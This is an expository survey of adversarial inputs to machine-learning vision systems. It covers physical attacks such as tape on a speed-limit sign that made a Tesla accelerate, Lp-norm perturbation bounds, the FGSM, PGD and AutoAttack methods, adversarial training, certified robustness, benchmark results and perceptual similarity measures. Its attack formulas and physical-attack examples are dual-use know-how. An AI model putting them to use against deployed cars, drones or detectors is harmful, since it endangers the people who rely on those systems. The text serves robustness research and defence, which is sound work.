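# Adversarial inputs and the operating settings of deployed machine-learning systems

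## What an adversarial input is and what it can change in a running system

McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes a test in which researchers stuck about two inches of black tape on a 35 mph speed limit sign, and a Tesla's camera classified it as an 85 mph sign. The car's cruise control took 85 mph as its set speed and began to accelerate, and the driver braked well before the car reached that speed.

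A road sign with that tape on it is an adversarial input, an input that someone has deliberately changed to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. A machine-learning model is a program whose internal numbers, called parameters, come from fitting the program to a large set of examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Researchers call the change, here the tape, an adversarial perturbation. It can be a visible object or a slight shift in every pixel of a photograph that most people would not notice.

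*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the reference taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, adds the condition that the attacker alters what the model receives once it is in use. Corrupting the training data is a different attack, which the taxonomy calls poisoning. Fog, dirt and a low sun also cause errors, but they are not adversarial because nobody chose them for their effect on the model. A deliberately chosen change can do far more damage than an accidental one of the same size.

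### Where the idea came from

Vassilev and colleagues trace the idea of adversarial inputs to work from 1988 and to two studies from 2004 that found adversarial examples for simple spam classifiers. The subject grew into a large research field after *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported the same weakness in deep neural networks, the layered models that had recently become the best available for recognising images.

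"Intriguing properties of neural networks" describes a search for the smallest change to a photograph's pixel values that would make a network output a wrong label chosen in advance. For every network studied and every sample tried, the search found a close version that was hard to distinguish from the original. In the printed examples, unrelated pictures were all labelled "ostrich". Over 64 images, the average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. The paper named these inputs "adversarial examples".

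In the same paper, a comparison on handwritten digits shows that the size of a change alone explains little of its effect on accuracy. The team added random noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the full range of pixel values. The digits became hard for a person to read, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Crafted changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced the network's accuracy to zero.

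*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers a simple explanation of how small changes to an input can greatly change a model's output. Consider a model that multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If every input value shifts by a small amount ε (epsilon, the cap on how far any one value may move), upward where the weight is positive and downward where it is negative, every shift raises the total. With *n* input values and an average weight size of *m*, the total rises by ε × *m* × *n*, so the effect grows with the number of input values even though ε stays the same. With 150,000 input values, an average weight size of 0.01 and an ε of 0.007, the total rises by about 10. Random noise mostly cancels out because it raises the total about as often as it lowers it. The paper argues that deep networks have the same weakness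 because designers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train.

Vassilev and colleagues mention one alternative to the linear account, which is that models may rely on fragile image features that do not match human perception. Theorists are still working on the question, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

### What the attacker knows and controls

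In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model completely, including its design and parameters, and can calculate which pixels to change and in which direction. Few outsiders know a commercial product that well, and researchers assume this knowledge mainly to test a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and can at most send inputs and see the outputs. This is often enough, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge. For example, the attacker may have the public model that a company used to build its service but not know the details of the service itself.

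An attacker can also build the perturbation on a substitute model and try it on the real one. If it works there too, the perturbation is said to transfer. Szegedy and colleagues found uneven transfer rates in an early test. They altered digits until one small network misclassified all of them, then gave the same digits to a second network of similar design, which misclassified 20.3%. When they altered digits to fool the second network instead, the first misclassified 6.6%. Larger random noise caused no errors in either network, so the perturbations did transfer to some extent, but a white-box success rate is a poor guide to how well the same perturbation will work on a closed product.

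McAfee's researchers relied on transfer: they developed stickers against their own webcam-fed classifier, then put them on signs in front of the Tesla's camera, whose software is proprietary. The stickers worked there too. The team kept using fewer stickers to find the point at which the effect would stop, and ended up with the single piece of tape, which kept little of the original calculation. Some real attackers seem to skip the calculation altogether. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector for phishing web pages, in which investigators found 100 adversarial samples among 4,600 that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring.

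Attacks can also be targeted or untargeted. A targeted attack aims to produce one particular wrong answer, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer. The difference matters considerably when a car's cruise control takes its speed from the signs its camera reads. If the camera mistakes a speed limit sign for a sign without a number, the cruise control receives no new speed, but if it misreads the limit as 85, the cruise control adopts 85 as its new speed.

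The last distinction is between digital and physical attacks, which differ in the attacker's access to the input. In a digital attack, the attacker sets the numbers that the system receives, for example by uploading an image file, and so controls every pixel. In a physical attack, the attacker uses objects, light or sound that a sensor then captures. The attacker controls only part of the scene, and the perturbation has to survive changes in distance, angle and lighting. An early example is printed eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition.

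### From the scene to the action

The model's output is one step in what a deployed system does. The full chain runs:

scene or file → sensor → preprocessing → model → tracking or memory → controller → action

*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) describes a small robot car with a camera that takes 30 frames a second at 640 by 480 pixels. Software keeps the bottom half of each frame, where the road is, and resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels. A neural network turns that picture into the coordinates of the point the car should head for. A controller converts the horizontal coordinate into a steering angle and uses the vertical one for speed, and the motors get a new command every 50 milliseconds. Because the software discards the top half of each frame, anything an attacker changes there never reaches the network.

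Full-size vehicles have more stages on both sides of the model. According to *SoK*, a survey of camera security by Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024), light passes through lenses and a colour filter to the sensor chip, and an image processor then reconstructs the colours and may also remove noise, rescale and compress the picture. Any of these steps can weaken or distort a finely tuned pattern before it reaches the model.

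*SoK*, a survey of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), lists object tracking, prediction of other road users' movements, planning and control as downstream stages. Many vehicles also combine cameras with radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The later stages can filter out an error that lasts for one frame, but they can also enlarge one that lasts longer. In one case the survey analyses, an attacker uses false laser returns to make a nonexistent moving car appear at medium distance. The tracker follows it, the prediction software extends its path towards the victim's vehicle, and the planner brakes hard to avoid the predicted collision.

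An image that someone uploads to an online service goes through fewer steps. It doesn't pass through a lens, and the process may end when the service displays an answer on a screen.

### Three things an input can change

The smallest effect is one wrong output, such as a stop sign labeled as a different sign or a face matched to the wrong name. A model with no memory gives the right answer again when it receives a clean input.

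An operating setting is a value that governs how a deployed system runs and outlasts any single output. A car passes a speed limit sign in a moment, but the cruise control holds the set speed until something replaces it. Camera exposure works in a similar way. Kühr and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which software uses the processed image to update the camera's exposure time and gain, so the light in one picture helps determine how the camera takes the next.

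An adversarial input can also change the distance a machine keeps, though this case is less obvious. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) studies drones that follow a person by camera. The tracking software draws a box around the person, and the drone flies forward or back to hold the box at its original size. A specially patterned umbrella makes the software draw a smaller box. The controller responds as if the person were moving away, and the drone comes closer. The umbrella changes the drone's distance without altering the stored reference size for the box, and the effect lasts as long as the umbrella keeps shrinking the box. Xie and colleagues produced this effect on three commercial drones.

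An input can also change the running state of the model itself, for example by changing how much computation it does. Vassilev and colleagues list "energy-latency" attacks, whose inputs make a model run slower and use more power. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) includes an attack of this type called SlowTrack, which adds fake object boxes so that a car's vision software takes longer to run.

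The other way is through values that the model updates while in use. Some services keep adjusting a model to incoming inputs because conditions drift away from the training data. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, consider a service that computes new parameters from each batch of images and then uses them to answer the whole batch. An attacker's images can therefore affect the answers for other people's images in the same batch. The attack succeeded about 90% of the time on images that carried a trigger pattern the attacker chose, and it left the overall spread of answers close to normal. The attacker could not see or edit anyone else's upload, so the trigger had to get into those images another way, such as through a patch on an object that the victim photographs.

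The three effects can lead to one another in ways that depend on the rest of the system. Choi, Alfeld and Ma (2026), in *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems*, model a self-driving car as a set of modes, including lane keeping, decelerating, passing, parking and stopped. In each mode, the attacker has a known probability α of forcing a chosen action; otherwise, the car does what it would have done without the attack. From these probabilities, they compute the best attack in each mode for an attacker who wants the car to stop.

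A false obstacle is enough to make a car brake if its settings favour braking. If they favour overtaking, the car drives around the obstacle, and the attacker needs something larger, such as an apparent blockage across several lanes. The best attack during lane keeping can even depend on the vulnerability of models that the car uses only when slowing down or parking. These results were calculated for a simplified car and not tested on the road, but they are a good reason not to infer a system's behaviour from the error rate of one model.

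### Editing the setting directly

All of these changes happen while the software works as its makers built it, unlike changes made by breaking into the system. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) distinguishes physical access to objects and sensors, remote access to signals and messages, and privileged access, which allows someone to modify stored data, parameters or configurations. An intruder with sufficient privileges could change the set speed to 85 directly, without putting tape on a sign. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the underlying platform to ordinary cybersecurity.

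Experiments do not always maintain this distinction. Nguyen, Lee and Husain assumed an attacker who was already inside the robot car's software. They changed camera pixels, within a fixed ε, just before the network received them. They also overwrote the steering messages after the network ran, which produced a large, steady steering error with almost no computation. An attacker with that access has little need for subtle pixel changes, so the small ε is weak evidence of danger. In a separate test, they projected false lane lines onto the track, which requires a projector but no access to the software. One of their pixel attacks also slowed the car's processing a great deal, but the delay came from running the attack's calculations on the car's computer, so it is not an example of an input that slows a model.

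### How small, and how much

Two questions apply to every attack of this kind: how small the change is, and how much it does.

Epsilon describes the size of a change only numerically. A perturbation counts as imperceptible only when people fail to detect it in a stated viewing test. The tape on the sign was inconspicuous, meaning visible but unlikely to arouse suspicion. McAfee reports that many people who saw the sign did not realise that anyone had altered it. The pixel values still changed by a large amount, because the black tape covered a white part of the sign.

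The second question must specify whether it concerns a component or the whole system. An attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, which may be to change the model's output (component level) or the behaviour of the whole product (system level). Zhang and colleagues warn that a successful attack on a component does not guarantee harm from the system. In McAfee's test, the 85 on the display was the component-level result and the car's acceleration was the system-level result. The acceleration seemed to occur only on the first version of the cruise control feature, after the driver had double-tapped a lever to switch it on.

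## The epsilon bound and how attacks are found inside it

Most research on adversarial inputs fixes epsilon first and then looks for the most damaging perturbation that stays within it. Write x for the original image, y for its correct label, f for the model and δ (delta) for the perturbation, a list of numbers to add to the pixel values. The loss L is a score that rises as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker's problem is then:

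maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

The double bars mean "the size of δ", and the small p indicates which Lp norm measures it. Researchers call the set of allowed perturbations the ball around x. In a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the wrong label they want and minimises the loss instead.

*Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (Borji, 2022) defines an adversarial example as any input less than ε from x that the model labels wrongly. The definition doesn't involve the loss, which attacks use only to find such inputs. Because the loss changes gradually, a search can use it to tell which small edits are helping, which it can't do with a label that changes abruptly.

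### Four measures of size

A colour image stores three numbers for each pixel, one each for red, green and blue, usually from 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide these numbers by 255 so that they range from 0 to 1. An L-infinity bound of 8/255, about 0.031, lets the attacker raise or lower each number by up to 8 on the original scale.

The table gives the size of a perturbation that uses all of this allowance, for the two image sizes most common in the research. CIFAR-10 contains images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as ships and frogs. ImageNet has a thousand classes, and models usually receive its photographs at 224 by 224.

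| Norm | What it measures | Size at 32 by 32 | Size at 224 by 224 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Number of values changed | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| L1 | Sum of all the changes, ignoring sign | 96 | 4,722 |
| L2 | Square root of the sum of squared changes | 1.74 | 12.2 |
| L-infinity | Largest change to any value | 0.031 | 0.031 |

The perturbation has the same L-infinity size in both images, but the larger image has 49 times as many values, so the L2 length is seven times as great. An attacker with an epsilon of 8/255 can therefore change a large photograph much more in total than a thumbnail.

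An L1 bound limits the total change to an image but not how that change is distributed. With an L1 budget of 20, an attacker can push 20 values from 0 to 1 or spread the same total over the whole image. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, measured how much attacks depend on concentrating the change. With a budget of 20, one attack fooled an undefended ImageNet model on 89% of the images it had classified correctly. When they also limited the change in any single value to 4/255, the attack still succeeded on 85%.

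### Why many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues used a model that adds up weighted inputs to explain why small changes can have a large effect. The same model can also be used to calculate how much more an attacker can change the score than random noise does. A 224 by 224 colour image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Suppose each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. If the attacker moves each value by 8/255 in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 150,528 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 47.

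If a coin toss decides the direction of each change, the increases and decreases mostly cancel, and the typical size of the net change grows only with the square root of the number of values. Here it is √150,528 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.12.

These two perturbations have the same size under every norm in the table, yet the crafted one moves the score 388 times as far. That ratio is the square root of the number of inputs, regardless of how large the weights are, so on a 32 by 32 image it is only 55. The figure of 47 does not predict the result for any particular model, because a real network is not a single sum and a network with more inputs may have smaller weights.

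The norm also determines the best attack on such a model. Under L-infinity, the attacker moves every value by the full ε. Under L2, the attacker moves each value in proportion to its weight, and under L1, the attacker puts the whole budget into the few values with the largest weights.

### From one step to many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, treats the network as if it were linear near x. It relies on the gradient of the loss, a list with one entry per input value that gives how fast the loss rises as that value rises. The attacker computes the gradient at x, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every value by ε in that direction:

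x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(f(x), y))

The attack then sets any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1. The whole attack takes about as much computation as one ordinary training step.

Because a network is only roughly linear, the gradient at x can be out of date by the time the image has moved by ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, credit the multi-step version to Madry and colleagues, who published it in 2017. It starts from a random point inside the ball and repeats one update:

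δ ← proj(δ + α · sign(∇L(f(x + δ), y)))

Here α is the step size, and "proj", the projection, pulls any value that has moved further than ε back to the edge of the ball. To generate attacks for training, Bartoldson and colleagues take ten steps of 2/255 inside a ball of radius 8/255.

Shirian and colleagues compared projecting at every step of the search with trimming a finished perturbation to fit the limits. Projecting at every step preserved up to 88 percentage points more attack success, because the search could make up elsewhere for what the projection removed.

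A better search for attacks lowers the measured accuracy of the same model. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives results for a CIFAR-10 model trained on ten-step PGD attacks. The model classified 83.7% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy was 52.0% under FGSM, 46.7% under ten steps of PGD, 45.9% under forty steps, and 44.4% under APGD, a more refined version of PGD.

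Robust accuracy measured this way is an upper limit on the true value, because when an attack fails on an image, the ball may still contain a successful perturbation that the search missed.

### AutoAttack

Researchers who test their own defence can easily choose an attack that happens to be weak against it. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published AutoAttack in 2020 to remove most of that choice. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail.

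The first two are forms of APGD, which sets its own step size. It starts with large steps and checks at intervals whether the loss is still rising. If progress has stalled, it halves the step and returns to the best point so far. One form uses the ordinary training loss. The other targets particular wrong labels and uses a loss built from ratios between the model's scores, so that very large scores do not make the gradient too small to be useful. The third attack, FAB, searches for the nearest point at which the label changes. The fourth, Square, uses no gradients. It alters random square patches and keeps the changes that make the model's answer worse.

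Accuracy can be much lower under AutoAttack than under plain PGD. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), one CIFAR-10 model scored 51.3% against fifty steps of PGD and 42.4% against AutoAttack, both at 8/255. Eleven robust ImageNet models listed in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) scored between 2.3 and 6.0 points lower under AutoAttack than under a hundred steps of PGD.

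Results on a face classifier show why testing with one attack is not enough. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) reports on a model with a defence meant to protect its training data. At an epsilon of 0.031, the model kept an accuracy of 88.8% against Square alone, but each of the two APGD attacks reduced its accuracy to less than 1%, and the four attacks together reduced it to zero. The same network without the defence fell from 95.8% accuracy on clean images to zero.

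The opposite failure, in which gradient attacks miss what a gradient-free search would find, happens when a defence makes the gradients uninformative, which researchers call gradient masking or obfuscation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) describes such a defence, in which part of the model first picks a label and the rest of the calculation depends on that choice. A tiny change in the input can flip this first label and make the internal values jump, so a gradient computed before the jump is of little use after it. Wang therefore built attacks on two smoother stand-ins for the model, added Square, and reported the lowest accuracy. RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for this research, uses AutoAttack as its standard but also accepts attacks that outsiders design for a particular defence.

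### Training on the attacks

Adversarial training puts the attacker's search inside the training process. For each batch of images, the software looks for the perturbation in the ball that raises the loss most, and then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed images. In symbols, training minimises over the parameters θ (theta) what the attacker maximises over δ:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

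The repeated searches are expensive. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a ten-step attack makes each round of training nine times as costly as normal.

Training on one-step attacks takes less compute, but the model may learn to resist only those attacks, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* describes an FGSM-trained model that classified 80.2% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly but none under AutoAttack at 12/255. The problem was still current in November 2026. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast training method that collapsed in about half its runs. With a safeguard, four runs finished without a collapse and reached 50.5% accuracy at 8/255.

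After adversarial training, a model should usually keep its answer on images like those in the training set, against perturbations like those the search found. This expectation is statistical, and the training does not prove that the answer will hold for any particular image.

### Certified bounds

A certified bound is such a proof. Randomised smoothing, a method for certifying L2 bounds, turns the classifier into a vote. The system makes many copies of the image, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ (sigma) to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. Suppose that label wins with probability p, which must be more than one half. Then no perturbation with an L2 length below the following radius can change the result:

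R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A perturbation shifts the cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds overlap so much that a class predicted for a clear majority of copies in one must still be the most common prediction in the other. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is about 1.16. In practice the system estimates p from a sample, so the certificate has a small, stated chance of being wrong.

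A fixed L2 radius covers much smaller L-infinity perturbations at higher resolution. On a 32 by 32 image, a radius of 1.16 covers every L-infinity perturbation up to a little over 5/255. On a 224 by 224 image, it covers only those up to about 0.75/255, or three quarters of a brightness step. More noise would widen the radius but make the images harder to classify.

A certificate guarantees that the answer stays the same inside the ball, but not that the answer is correct. Neither certificates nor adversarial training cover inputs outside the ball. Borji points out that a rotation a person would hardly notice can be a very large change under an Lp norm. The tape on the speed limit sign was also far outside an L-infinity ball of radius 8/255.

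### Why 8/255

The use of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 goes back to the 2017 paper by Madry and colleagues. The value suits a benchmark because an undefended model fails almost completely at that size, which leaves plenty of room to measure improvement, and because most researchers regard the change as slight. Whether people can see the change has to be tested separately, by experiment.

Once many papers had used 8/255, later papers had to use it too if they wanted to compare results. It is still the default in *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness testing. RobustBench says it began with the L-infinity and L2 settings because they were the most studied. For ImageNet the usual value is 4/255, which *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) calls the most common setting. On a 224 by 224 image, a full perturbation of 4/255 has an L2 length of about 6.1, more than three times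 that of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image, so the smaller number does not make ImageNet the easier test.

### How robust the best models are

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) recorded the following as the best entries on RobustBench in July 2026. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size as CIFAR-10 but a hundred classes.

| Test set | Bound | Accuracy on clean images | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|
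| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | L-infinity, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of nearly all models without adversarial training to below 10%. Adversarial training makes models more robust but less accurate on clean images. Bunzel put the top robust model's clean accuracy 5.9 points below that of the best ordinary model on CIFAR-10, and 12.2 points below on ImageNet.

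The leaderboard's newest model also dates from 2024. All four records in the table come from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which added a filter to models that had already been adversarially trained. Where an internal value is close to its average over the training set, the filter replaces it with that average, which removes small variations. On CIFAR-10 this raised robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%. No gradient passes through the filter where it replaces a value, so the team added it after training. The missing gradient also hinders gradient attacks, so an attack designed specifically for the filter would test the 1.6-point gain better than AutoAttack alone.

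Some papers report higher figures that are not on the leaderboard. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a billion-parameter model on about a billion web images, and it reached 71.0% on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255. They tested it on RobustBench's selection of 5,000 images, so the comparison with 62.12% is fair. Kai Wang's *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* reports 76.4% on CIFAR-10, but with a different attack procedure, so the figure is not directly comparable with the leaderboard's. The underlying model scored 74.1% in the same test without the new component.

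Larger models and more data will probably not close the gap on CIFAR-10. Bartoldson and colleagues trained many models of different sizes, fitted a curve to the results and found that it levelled off near 90%. They estimated that reaching human performance, even with unlimited training images, would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available.

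Part of the missing 10% seems to come from the test itself. The best model misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under attack. After three team members and GPT-4 tried to label those attacked images, the team judged 727 of them invalid because they no longer clearly showed their labelled class, and some looked like a different one. This was a small study by people who knew the project. Still, it weakens the method's assumption that the right answer stays the same everywhere in the ball, which sometimes fails at 8/255 on a 32 by 32 image.

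### One norm does not cover another

Robustness inside one ball does not guarantee robustness inside another, because balls of different shapes can contain different perturbations. On ImageNet, the usual test sizes are 4/255 for L-infinity, 2 for L2 and 75 for L1. The L2 ball of size 2 lets an attacker change four values from 0 to 1, which is more than 60 times the largest change a model trained at 4/255 encounters in any value during training. An attacker who shifts every value by 4/255 stays within the L-infinity limit but reaches about three times the L2 limit.

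In practice, some of the protection carries over to other norms. Wang and colleagues trained their large model only against L-infinity attacks. The project's code repository, UCSC-VLAA's *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), lists its accuracy as 71.0% under L-infinity, 70.4% under L2 and 46.7% under L1. The L2 and L1 results were about 14 and 13 points better than those of earlier models trained for L-infinity, so more scale helped even against attacks left out of training. An attacker who could switch from L-infinity to L1 would still raise the model's error rate by about 24 points.

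## How researchers test whether people can see a perturbation

An Lp norm compares two images one pixel value at a time. It does not account for where in the picture the changes fall or what surrounds them, although both affect what a person notices. The distance between two images under a norm can therefore be large when they look the same, or small when a person can easily tell them apart.

Hardly anyone would notice if a 224-by-224-pixel photograph of an awning with vertical black and white stripes, each 16 pixels wide, moved one pixel to the right. Yet the shift changes every value along 13 stripe edges from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The L-infinity size of that change is 1, the largest possible, and its L2 length is about 93, more than seven times that of a perturbation that changes every value by 8/255.

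Faint noise on a clear sky has the opposite effect. The norm is small because no pixel value needs to change by more than a few of the 255 steps, but the noise can show as grain. The same noise is much harder to see on grass because the detail hides it, an effect vision scientists call masking.

### How much change people notice

Psychologists call the smallest change a person can notice the just-noticeable difference. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) measured it for three photographs (a panda, a macaw and a cat) at 299 by 299 pixels. Participants pressed an arrow key to strengthen a perturbation one step at a time and stopped when they first saw a difference. They could go back to the original at any time. The team recruited 68 people online and kept the 42 who passed all four attention checks.

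The size of the largest change to any value explained very little about whether participants saw a perturbation. Many did not see a change of 128 steps to a single red value. But the median participant noticed a change of only 6 steps, which is within an L-infinity bound of 8/255, when it covered a square of 101 by 101 pixels in the panda photograph.

In the cat photograph, the team altered 288 red values by equal amounts. The median participant needed a change of 62 steps to see it when the values were scattered at random, but only 37 steps when they lay around the cat's eyes. For a given number of steps, every Lp norm assigns both perturbations the same size because they alter the same number of values, so no choice of p can explain the difference. Among the measures the team tested, the L3 norm came closest to a constant threshold, though people's thresholds still varied widely under it.

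The experiment also gives a rough threshold for noticing crafted noise. On the panda image, the median participant noticed an FGSM perturbation when the average change was about 4 steps per value, half the usual 8/255. The test made detection fairly easy because the picture changed in place and participants could always return to the original with a few key presses.

Sen and colleagues also looked at why attack papers use these norms. Of the 32 papers they surveyed, 27 measured perturbations with a pixel norm. Half of the 27 did so because earlier papers had, and a fifth of the 27 assumed, without giving evidence, that the norm matches human perception well.

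### Measures designed to match eyesight

Engineers who work on image compression had already developed measures of visible damage, and attack researchers borrowed them. The most common is the structural similarity index (SSIM). It compares small windows of the two images, x and y, and multiplies three terms:

SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + C₁) / (μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)] × [(2σₓσᵧ + C₂) / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)] × [(σₓᵧ + C₃) / (σₓσᵧ + C₃)]

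Here μ is the average brightness in a window, σ is the standard deviation of the brightness, σₓᵧ is the covariance between the windows, and the constants C prevent division by values near zero. The first term compares brightness, the second compares contrast, and the third compares the pattern of light and dark. The score for the image is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1.

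LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) estimates how similar two images look to people. It runs both images through a neural network already trained on images, compares the network's internal values at several layers, and combines the differences using weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. Identical images score 0, and higher scores mean the images are less similar.

Colour-difference measures convert pixels from red, green and blue into a space such as Lab, which has one coordinate for lightness and two for colour. The coordinates are spaced so that equal distances look about equally different. *Anti-I2V* (2026) describes a method that protects photographs from being turned into fake videos by adding perturbations in Lab. The paper argues that people notice these changes less, even though they can change the red, green and blue values a lot. The method's SSIM was 0.80,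 the lowest of six methods compared, while its LPIPS of 0.200 was the third best. These scores cannot show whether the argument is right, because that depends on what people see.

Just-noticeable-difference models predict how much each part of an image can change before people notice. The limit is higher in busy areas than in smooth ones. A related measure, most apparent distortion (MAD), uses one model for whether people detect faint damage and another for how clearly visible damage affects the image's appearance.

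Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, compared many such measures with people's ratings. They made 360 adversarial images from 12 photographs, using six attacks at five strengths. In a laboratory with controlled lighting, 18 people saw each image beside its original and graded the damage from "imperceptible" to "very annoying". A correlation of 1 between a measure and the average grades would mean that the measure predicted them perfectly.

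| Measure | Correlation with people's grades | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAD | 0.977 | 0.973 |
| SSIM | 0.936 | 0.939 |
| L2 | 0.914 | 0.958 |
| L0 | 0.885 | 0.915 |
| L-infinity | 0.517 | 0.645 |

Fezza and colleagues conclude that Lp norms are unsuitable, but their results mainly count against L-infinity. L2 ranked the images slightly better than SSIM did. The images ranged from apparently untouched to badly damaged, which makes a high correlation easier to get. The measures do worse near the threshold of visibility, where attackers want to be. Sen and colleagues found that SSIM scores at the just-noticeable point varied with the type of perturbation.

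### Comparing a perturbation with ordinary edits

An LPIPS score of 0.07 means little by itself, so some researchers compare it with the scores of familiar edits. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* for attacks on models that answer questions about pictures. Their perturbations change the model's apparent confidence without changing its answer. They also scored the same images after saving them as high-quality JPEG files and, separately, after cropping them by two pixels and resizing them.

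In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) report the same two scores for a public set of adversarial images they built to test detectors of AI-generated pictures.

| Source | Change to the image | LPIPS (lower is closer) | SSIM (higher is closer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khanmohammadi and colleagues | JPEG at quality 95 | 0.006 | 0.967 |
| Khanmohammadi and colleagues | Attack at 8/255 | 0.067 | 0.892 |
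| Khanmohammadi and colleagues | Two-pixel crop, resized | 0.074 | 0.696 |
| Eddoubi and colleagues | Attack at 8/255 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| Eddoubi and colleagues | Attack at 16/255 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| Eddoubi and colleagues | Attack at 32/255 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

Measured by LPIPS, the attack at 8/255 changes an image about as much as the small crop does and eleven times as much as the JPEG copy does. The crop scores much worse than the attack on SSIM because it moves edges by a pixel or two, and SSIM falls when the image windows it compares no longer line up.

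Khanmohammadi and colleagues "make no claim of invisibility" and say that a minority of their perturbations are perceptible on close inspection. Averages obscure these cases. The highest LPIPS score in their tests was 0.385, almost six times the mean. Eddoubi and colleagues also decline to call their perturbations imperceptible at any of the three sizes. They note that a low LPIPS score shows only that the measured distortion is low, not that people cannot see the change.

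*Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) interprets a similar score more generously, describing an attack with an LPIPS of about 0.24 as "reasonably imperceptible". The attack's SSIM was about 0.96, whereas the RAID images with the same LPIPS had an SSIM of 0.63. The paper notes that JPEG compression produced lower LPIPS scores than the attack despite significant visible damage. A single score is therefore weak evidence that people will not notice a change, particularly if the researchers chose the measure after designing the attack.

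### Learned measures can be attacked too

LPIPS is itself a neural network, so small crafted changes can make its scores wrong too. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) used sets of three images, a reference and two distorted copies. They kept 12,227 sets in which all five human judges had picked the same copy as closer to the reference, then perturbed that copy until the measure scored the other copy as closer.

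Among the sets where LPIPS had originally matched the human choice, PGD reversed the result in 78% without changing any pixel value by more than about 4 steps out of 255. Changing a single pixel reversed it in 82% of them, though the images were only 64 by 64 pixels, so one pixel was a larger share of the picture than in a photograph. Older measures also failed, though less often in some tests. PGD reversed 54% of SSIM's results and 24% of L2 distance's.

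Perturbations built against one version of LPIPS also transferred to other measures. In the strongest transfer test, which combined PGD with slight geometric warping, the perturbations reversed 43% of the correct results from a version of LPIPS built on a different network and 13% of those from a version that Ghildyal and Liu had designed to tolerate small shifts.

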